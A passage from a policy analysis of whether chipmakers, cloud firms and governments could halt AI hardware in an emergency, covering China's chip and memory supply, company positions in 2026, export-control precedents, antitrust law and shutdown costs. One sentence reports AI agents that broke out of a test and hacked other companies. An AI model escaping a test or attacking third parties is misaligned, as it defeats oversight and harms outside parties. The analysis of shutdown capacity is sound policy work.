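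SMIC is also vulnerable because its machines come largely from ASML, which could stop servicing them. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun producing its own advanced DUV machines for limited commercial use. If they work well, they could eventually replace ASML's machines in SMIC's factories. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, is cautious about such news. In October, he said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that China had claimed a DUV machine of this general type years earlier, and that he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

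### Stacking chips to make up for older machines

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one layer of logic on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of older transistors could match the density of one layer of much smaller ones. Huawei says its 2026 phone chip, the first to use the technique, has 54% more transistors per unit area than the previous model.

Phone chips are an easy place to start with stacking because they are small and give off little heat. At the defect rate in the table, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from the largest dies would. TrendForce reports that the first stacked Ascend chip, the 990, is expected around 2030. Nvidia plans to sell stacked chips in 2028, using a far more advanced TSMC process.

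Stacking still depends partly on foreign suppliers. It requires machines that align two pieces of silicon and join their copper contacts, and the leading makers are Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria. Their machines are not under export controls. According to Epoch AI, Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of 2025. A coalition that included European governments could cut off these sales, although China's Naura introduced a competing machine in March 2026.

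### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the weakest part of China's chip supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese company could make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume as of November 2026, and the United States bars the three foreign makers from selling it to China.

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is the closest to becoming an alternative supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of 2026. About 20% to 30% of its HBM3E stacks work, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's. At 25%, CXMT would need 2.8 times as many wafers (70 ÷ 25) as SK Hynix to make the same number of working stacks. In tests, its stacks performed more like the previous generation. CXMT is building a packaging plant in Shanghai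 that will cost at least $2.5 billion and is due by the end of 2026. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024 but has no confirmed output.

Epoch's estimate of Huawei's production shows how much depends on memory from elsewhere:

| Source of memory for 2026 Ascend chips | Chips |
|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, which Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
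| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips, which it based on forecasts of CXMT's wafer production, may be too high. Each chip needs four stacks of HBM, so CXMT and XMC would have to supply almost a million working stacks, but Tom's Hardware reported that neither company was producing in volume by November. Sources also disagree about the memory in the 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips. Tom's Hardware says a card with that chip carries HBM from a source Huawei has not named. Epoch thinks the chip uses a cheaper kind of memory, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM.

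If Epoch is right, Huawei is still making AI chips despite the ban on HBM, but the ban has pushed half its output into less versatile ones. The 950PR has only 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, half as much as the 910C. It is better suited to processing a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation, than to generating the answer, which requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly.

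Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. That is around 1% of Nvidia's output, down from almost 4% in 2026. Over the same years, Beijing may be requiring Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips.

### The EUV prototype

The best evidence that China may one day do without ASML is a December 2025 Reuters report, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*. It cited two people who said that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and some worked under false names. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip when the report was published.

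The same two people said the government's target for working chips was 2028, but those close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The machine's main weakness is its optics. ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for extremely precise mirrors that take months to make, and the Chinese team has struggled to get anything comparable. The team also salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand. One machine can be built this way, but it would be hard to build dozens, and Samsung has ordered about 20 for a single factory.

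ASML built its first prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2001, and the technology did not produce commercially available chips until 2019. China should need less time because it can study working machines. But a factory also needs suitable masks, light-sensitive coatings and years of experience in keeping the machines clean.

In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Later that month the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source. The company claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and that the light source will be on the market in three to five years. Jo reports that it performs far below what commercial chipmaking requires. The light source is also only one part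 of an EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 components. South Korean experts suggested to Jo that such announcements may be meant to attract funding or persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless.

### A small supply chain after a halt

China's chip output is too small to replace TSMC's, but it could still matter a great deal in a shutdown. Epoch thinks Huawei could produce a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using Chinese memory. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, or to run about 60,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. A coalition without China therefore could not rely on halting chip production to prevent new training there.

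A halt in TSMC's production could still reduce the world's total computing power for some years. Suppose TSMC stopped production at the end of 2026, when the world had about 53 million H100-equivalents, and a fifth of the remaining stock wore out each year. About 11 million would be lost in the first year. Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 would replace less than a tenth of that, and the other Chinese designers would not replace the rest.

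By the end of 2030, about 22 million of the original 53 million would be left, and about 4 million would wear out the following year. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, Huawei makes between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At that rate the world's stock would be growing again, and nearly all the new chips would be in a country outside the coalition.

That scenario assumes China can keep importing equipment. A coalition prepared to halt TSMC would presumably also stop ASML from servicing SMIC's machines and stop other foreign toolmakers from supplying China. China's output might then fall before it rose.

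### Conflicting forecasts

Forecasters disagree about when China could supply itself, partly because they are looking at different links in the chain:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | SMIC's capacity will be more than enough for a large domestic demand for logic dies |
| People close to China's EUV project | December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype by about 2030 |
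| Ahn Jin-ho | April 2026 | EUV machines fit for mass production are unlikely within a decade |
| Langdao Silex | October 2026 | A commercial EUV light source between 2029 and 2031 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Even with very fast growth in memory, Huawei's output in 2030 will be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028 |

SemiAnalysis and Epoch disagree less than they seem to, since both name HBM as the bottleneck. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about China than either, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That seems overstated, because a hundred times Epoch's estimate for 2026 is 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

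Forecasts disagree mainly about the 2030s. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a forecast that China has "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030, on the grounds that China might master EUV by then and that American data centres will run short of electricity before Chinese ones do. Ahn's forecast implies that China is unlikely to master EUV before the second half of the 2030s.

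The first early test of Epoch's forecast will come when Huawei's foreign memory runs out. Analysts can take new Ascend chips apart and identify who made the components, which is how they found TSMC's logic dies and Korean memory in the 910C. If Huawei sells around a million H100-equivalents in 2028 and most of their high-bandwidth memory is Chinese, the forecast will look about right. If it sells several million, that would mean China had solved its memory problem much faster than Epoch expected.

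China will have a real alternative to ASML's EUV machines when a Chinese factory sells chips made on Chinese ones, in large numbers and at a yield high enough to continue without unlimited subsidy. If that happens by about 2030, Ahn will have been too sceptical and ASML will no longer be a choke point for the whole world. If China is still announcing light sources and prototypes in 2032, the coalition will probably keep its hold on the most advanced chips well into the 2030s.

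## Whether the firms and governments would act

Together, 11 companies and the four governments with authority over them could stop most of the world's AI hardware, but most of them would lose by doing so. The events of 2022 to 2026 suggest that suppliers quickly stop serving foreign customers when their own government orders it. There is much less evidence about what they would do if the dangerous system were their own, or belonged to a customer they could not easily replace.

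### What the cloud firms have at stake

Cloud firms could act fastest, and three of the largest own shares in developers they might have to cut off. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon was to hold 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after the developer's stock-market listing in November 2026. At the planned share price, the two stakes were worth between $260 billion and $290 billion. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, though later funding rounds may have reduced its share.

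Amazon and Google could survive losing their stakes in Anthropic. Amazon's stake was worth about 5% of its market value, and Google's about 4% of that of its parent company, Alphabet. Amazon also holds notes it can exchange for more Anthropic shares, which would raise its exposure to between 9% and 10%. Much of the stakes' value is paper profit. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), Amazon has paid in $13 billion since 2023 and promised up to $20 billion more.

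The shares carry no votes, so neither company could use them to make Anthropic switch off a model. The companies' power over Anthropic comes from supplying its computing.

Suppliers' sales of computing power are probably a bigger obstacle to a shutdown than their shares in AI companies. *Anthropic's S-1* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Anthropic had contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the part for computing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so it can pay only if it keeps growing very fast. A shutdown that ruined the company would cost its suppliers far more in lost contracts than in lost shares. A suspension of a few days would put little of that money at risk, and while chips are scarce, cloud companies could rent the idle ones to other customers.

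Amazon and Google also earn money by selling Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through the two firms, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. But both firms compete with Anthropic. Google would lose its commission if it cut off Anthropic, but it might win some of those customers for its own models. Anthropic told investors that its dependence on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing.

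### What the chipmakers have at stake

Nvidia gets about nine tenths of its revenue from data centres, so a long halt to AI would destroy most of its business. TSMC could lose less by refusing only AI work, because it could offer the spare wafers to phone and PC makers, though probably at lower prices.

ASML cannot cut off only AI chip production, because its customers use the same EUV machines to make AI chips and phone chips. It would have to give up its most valuable business over a danger that comes from only some of those chips.

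### Where they stood in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating safety standards across the industry and seeking international cooperation. The responses came from several firms that a cut-off coalition would need:

| Firm | Its part in a cut-off | Position in September 2026 |
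|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stops its own models | Called for a slower pace and committed itself to outside evaluators |
| OpenAI | Stops its own models | Agreed with Amodei and promised evaluators similar access |
| Google | Owns about a quarter of AI chips and designs TPUs | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path |
| Microsoft | Hosts OpenAI's models | Echoed the concern and published a code of conduct for its models |
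| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Owns some of the largest data centres | Elon Musk said that Amodei was right |
| Amazon | Hosts Anthropic's models and designs Trainium chips | Did not support an industry-wide slowdown |
| Nvidia | Designed about two thirds of installed computing power | Rejected a slowdown |

The Financial Express article *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* reports most of these positions. An Amazon spokesperson told the outlet that the company did not see "a choice between progress and safety" and that developers should release models only after rigorous testing.

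Agreeing with Amodei did not commit anyone to a shutdown. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*, he explained that pacing meant taking more time to test models and strengthen protections before the models became more powerful, not ending training or technical progress. Microsoft promised in its code that its models would never resist a human who tried to shut them down, but this does not show that Microsoft would be willing to shut them down itself.

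Mowshowitz, a commentator who read Anthropic's share prospectus closely, concludes that the company will admit evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed in using AI to improve AI. A company in that position might welcome an order that bound all its competitors but refuse to stop before they did.

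OpenAI paused the training of new models on its own after a group of its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked other companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. It later resumed training. The pause is evidence that a developer will accept some delay after an incident, but it applied only to future models, and customers could still use the existing ones.

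Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CBS News that the world had a "0% chance" of ending in 2030 and that scaring people was irresponsible. He suggested that companies asking for a slowdown might want protection from legal liability. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts the 0% claim with his remark a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, and Tiền Phong reports that in mid-September Huang still thought laboratories could pause their own work when they lost control of it, without waiting for the government. He seems to regard stopping as the developer's job, so Nvidia would be unlikely to withhold chips from a developer that wanted to continue.

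Investors reacted to talk of a slower pace on Monday 14 September. Nvidia's shares fell 3% to $210.96, AMD's fell 4% and Intel's 6%, while SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, lost 11%. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no material slowdown. Nvidia has about 24 billion shares, so the fall removed roughly $150 billion from its value. If talk of a slower pace could cost Nvidia's shareholders that much in a day, its directors would expect a much larger loss from refusing to supply chips.

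### Governments in a contest

President Donald Trump sided with Huang. On the day the shares fell, he telephoned Huang during a conference in Los Angeles, and Huang held a microphone to the phone so the audience could hear. Trump objected that slowing down would help China, and Huang agreed. Trump also posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" online that day.

Whether rival governments can agree to halt depends on how much each thinks it would gain by continuing alone. Suppose each government values a joint halt at 4, continuing while the other halts at 3, both continuing at 2, and halting alone at 0. If it thinks the other will halt with probability q, halting is worth 4q on average and continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so it should halt when q is above two thirds. Inspections could make a halt possible by raising each side's confidence that the other will halt.

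But if winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3, continuing is worth 2 + 3q, which is more than the 4q from stopping at any probability. Inspections cannot help in that case, because each government would continue even if it were certain the other had stopped. Trump's slogan describes this second situation. A government could change its mind if an accident persuaded it that the "winner" would be harmed too.

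### Chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023

Governments have already made suppliers withhold technology from a whole country. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its first broad rule restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The rule needed support from Japan and the Netherlands because Tokyo Electron and ASML could otherwise have kept selling tools that American firms could not.

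| Date | Event | Days since the US rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States releases its rule | 0 |
| 23 May 2023 | Japan publishes its rule | 228 |
| 30 June 2023 | The Netherlands publishes its rule | 266 |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan's rule takes effect | 289 |
| 1 September 2023 | The Dutch rule takes effect | 329 |

The allies took nine to eleven months to bring their controls into force, even though they were friendly governments and each had only one or a few leading toolmakers to regulate.

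The United States got some results much sooner by regulating people. Its rule also restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories, and within a week ASML had told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The US government did not need Dutch approval for this because it has authority over its own citizens wherever they work. The same method might stop some servicing of EUV machines in an emergency, but ASML's Dutch engineers could keep working until their own government acted.

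Chinese buyers took advantage of the delay. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML attributed much of the increase to a backlog of older orders, so not all of it was stockpiling. Chinese factories still make chips with the many machines they received between the first American rule and the end of 2023.

An emergency might make allies move faster, because the danger would be more obvious and they could use powers that already exist. But Japan and the Netherlands were asked to give up sales to one country, whereas they would lose sales everywhere in a halt to AI, so they might want more evidence before agreeing.

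### Remote access in November 2026

Nvidia responded to a later American rule within days. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts renting AI chips to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It took effect on 19 November. A week later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, in an article that CNA republished as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

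Under the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to those four countries or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. They also need one to supply any data centre in the world that gives a company from an embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

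That limit is far below the 10,000 chips at the bottom of Barnett's range for training a leading model, but it still allows a good deal of inference. At 16 chips a copy, 750 H100s could hold about 46 copies of a one-terabyte model. The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

Nvidia went further than the rule required. Its manufacturing partners, including Dell and Supermicro, told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, even though the rule let exporters apply for licences. Nvidia declined to comment, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. An executive at a cloud firm complained that nobody knew how to apply. Anthropic had also cut off more customers than Washington demanded when it withdrew Mythos and Fable in June. Vague orders with severe penalties may therefore lead firms to stop supplying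 a broad range of customers quickly, including many who have done nothing wrong.

The halt also continued through a change in Nvidia's leadership. Huang had briefly lost his post as chief executive that month, and some in the industry hoped his return would soften enforcement. People with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times there was little sign of this. A company can obey an order to withhold chips even if its chief executive opposes slowing AI.

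Nvidia may not have given up much money. It booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but that included some sales to Taiwan and China. Buyers elsewhere would also probably take the chips. Its customers in Southeast Asia were worse off. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singapore company that planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

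The ten days between the rule's release and the report of the halt also don't include the time spent writing the rule, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls long-awaited. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it had issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Officials who had to start drafting a rule after an emergency began would take much longer.

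### How the rule reaches installed chips

Stopping shipments did not affect chips already in Malaysian or Singaporean data centres. The November rule is meant to cover those chips by requiring the owner of a foreign data centre to get American permission to start renting a large amount of computing power to a restricted company, even if the chips arrived before the change. Data centres already renting to such customers had 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

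An owner who ignores that deadline risks losing future deliveries, but the government does not switch off the chips already installed. This threat works well on a data centre that plans to expand and much less well on one that already has all the chips it needs.

The threat to withhold new chips would work even less well during a general halt in production, because an owner who cannot buy new chips anyway loses no future supply by disobeying. A coalition that wanted owners to switch off their chips would do better to keep some future supply available as a reward, or to rely on other penalties. The Commerce Department mentions import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and sanctions on individual foreign companies.

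Policy can also reverse before a refusal has had much effect. In January 2026 the same bureau loosened its controls on China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which let officials consider some chip sales case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Ten months later the bureau was tightening access to rented chips. An owner who expected another reversal might wait for it.

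### When the dangerous system is the supplier's own

In both the tool controls and the remote-access rule, a government told its companies to stop serving foreigners, and those foreigners' competitors in the government's own country stood to gain. The situation would be nearly the opposite in an emergency involving a model that Google had built and was running on its own TPUs. Google would lose revenue, its competitors would gain its customers, and the government might fear falling behind China.

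Export licences would be of little use, since the chips would already be in Google's buildings and there might be no foreign customer. Google would also know the most about the danger. Its staff could see the model's behaviour first but might hesitate to report something that could bring lawsuits or lower the share price. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could reduce this problem if they were free to warn the government.

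In other ways, a company's own model is the easiest to stop. Google could stop its model on its own in minutes, without breaking a contract, finding a customer's hidden accounts or persuading a supplier. A cloud firm that stops somebody else's model might breach its contract with that customer, although Amazon's standard terms let it suspend a customer whose activity creates a security risk for its service or for third parties.

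A developer is more likely to act when it can stop one model and keep selling another. OpenAI could withdraw its newest model and return customers to the previous version, losing some sales for a while. Stopping every advanced model would leave it with almost nothing to sell. The evidence from 2026 supports some confidence that developers would withdraw a single model, but gives little reason to expect them to stop all their advanced models without a government order.

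### Joint refusal and competition law

Companies that agreed with one another to cut off an AI developer could break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement by competitors not to deal with a particular customer is called a group boycott. American courts are especially hostile to group boycotts when the companies control something the customer needs to stay in business, which would probably include computing power.

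Good intentions are not a complete defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that an industry could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. An industry-wide agreement to slow AI because rivalry makes companies careless would look rather similar to the engineers' ban.

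An agreement to isolate one system that was attacking hospitals would be easier to defend, since it would address a specific danger without restricting competition. A judge would probably look at how strong the evidence was and how long the refusal lasted. But companies would have to decide before they knew how a court would rule, and an American plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses. If a wrongly targeted developer lost $2 billion in profit, the companies could owe it $6 billion. European regulators can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

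Suspicion about motives would increase the legal risk. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to shape regulation in a way that prevented competition. A smaller developer cut off by Google, Amazon and Microsoft would argue in court that they too were preventing competition, and it could point to their stakes in its rivals.

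Companies can avoid most of the antitrust risk of a joint shutdown by acting separately. American law generally lets a company choose its own customers, so Amazon could suspend a dangerous system and tell the public why. Microsoft could then make its own decision. This is slower than an agreement, and it fails if each company waits for another to move. Companies may also lobby the government together for a shutdown order, because the law protects joint petitions even when the companies would benefit. Once an official orders each company to stop, the companies no longer need an agreement.

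Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one such agreement let medical suppliers share information and divide up scarce goods, but it took effect only in August 2020, five months after the United States declared a national emergency. An agreement for AI shutdowns would therefore be useful mainly if companies and officials had completed it in advance. It would also need to cover foreign law, since American antitrust protection would not apply to ASML or Samsung in their home countries.

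### What a broad cloud refusal would cost

Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 gives a rough idea of the cost of switching off the large clouds completely. A fault in the system that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted its data centres in northern Virginia for about 15 hours. The outage affected banks, messaging services and the British tax authority's website, among others. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of between $38 million and $581 million.

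Scaled to a full day, that is between about $60 million and $930 million. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 2.3 times Amazon's cloud revenue, so a similar failure at all three would cost between $140 million and $2.2 billion a day, or between $1 billion and $15 billion a week. Switching them off would almost certainly cost more. Insurance covers only part of the damage, and many policies pay nothing for the first several hours. The failure also affected only one region and lasted less than a day, and a hospital that can manage on paper for an afternoon may be in serious trouble by the end of a week.

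Switching off only the AI services would be much cheaper than switching off the whole cloud. The three firms' cloud revenue was about $102 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a third of it came from AI, as in the cloud market as a whole, the firms would lose about $370 million a day. Their customers would lose more, but tax offices and hospitals could keep using ordinary databases.

These figures help explain why a company might refuse to join a worthwhile shutdown. Amazon would lose about $1.1 billion a week in AI sales. Suppose a week's shutdown would prevent a disaster causing $1 trillion of damage, of which Amazon would bear 1%, or $10 billion. Amazon would gain from taking part only if it thought the disaster was at least 11% likely. If the shutdown cost $26 billion in total, the world would gain from it at any probability above 2.6%.

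Between 2.6% and 11%, Amazon's interests would conflict with the world's. A government could order Amazon to stop, or promise to replace its lost sales. Paying all three cloud companies $2.6 billion for the week would add up to a tenth of the shutdown's assumed total cost. If the payment were agreed beforehand, officials would not have to negotiate it during an emergency.
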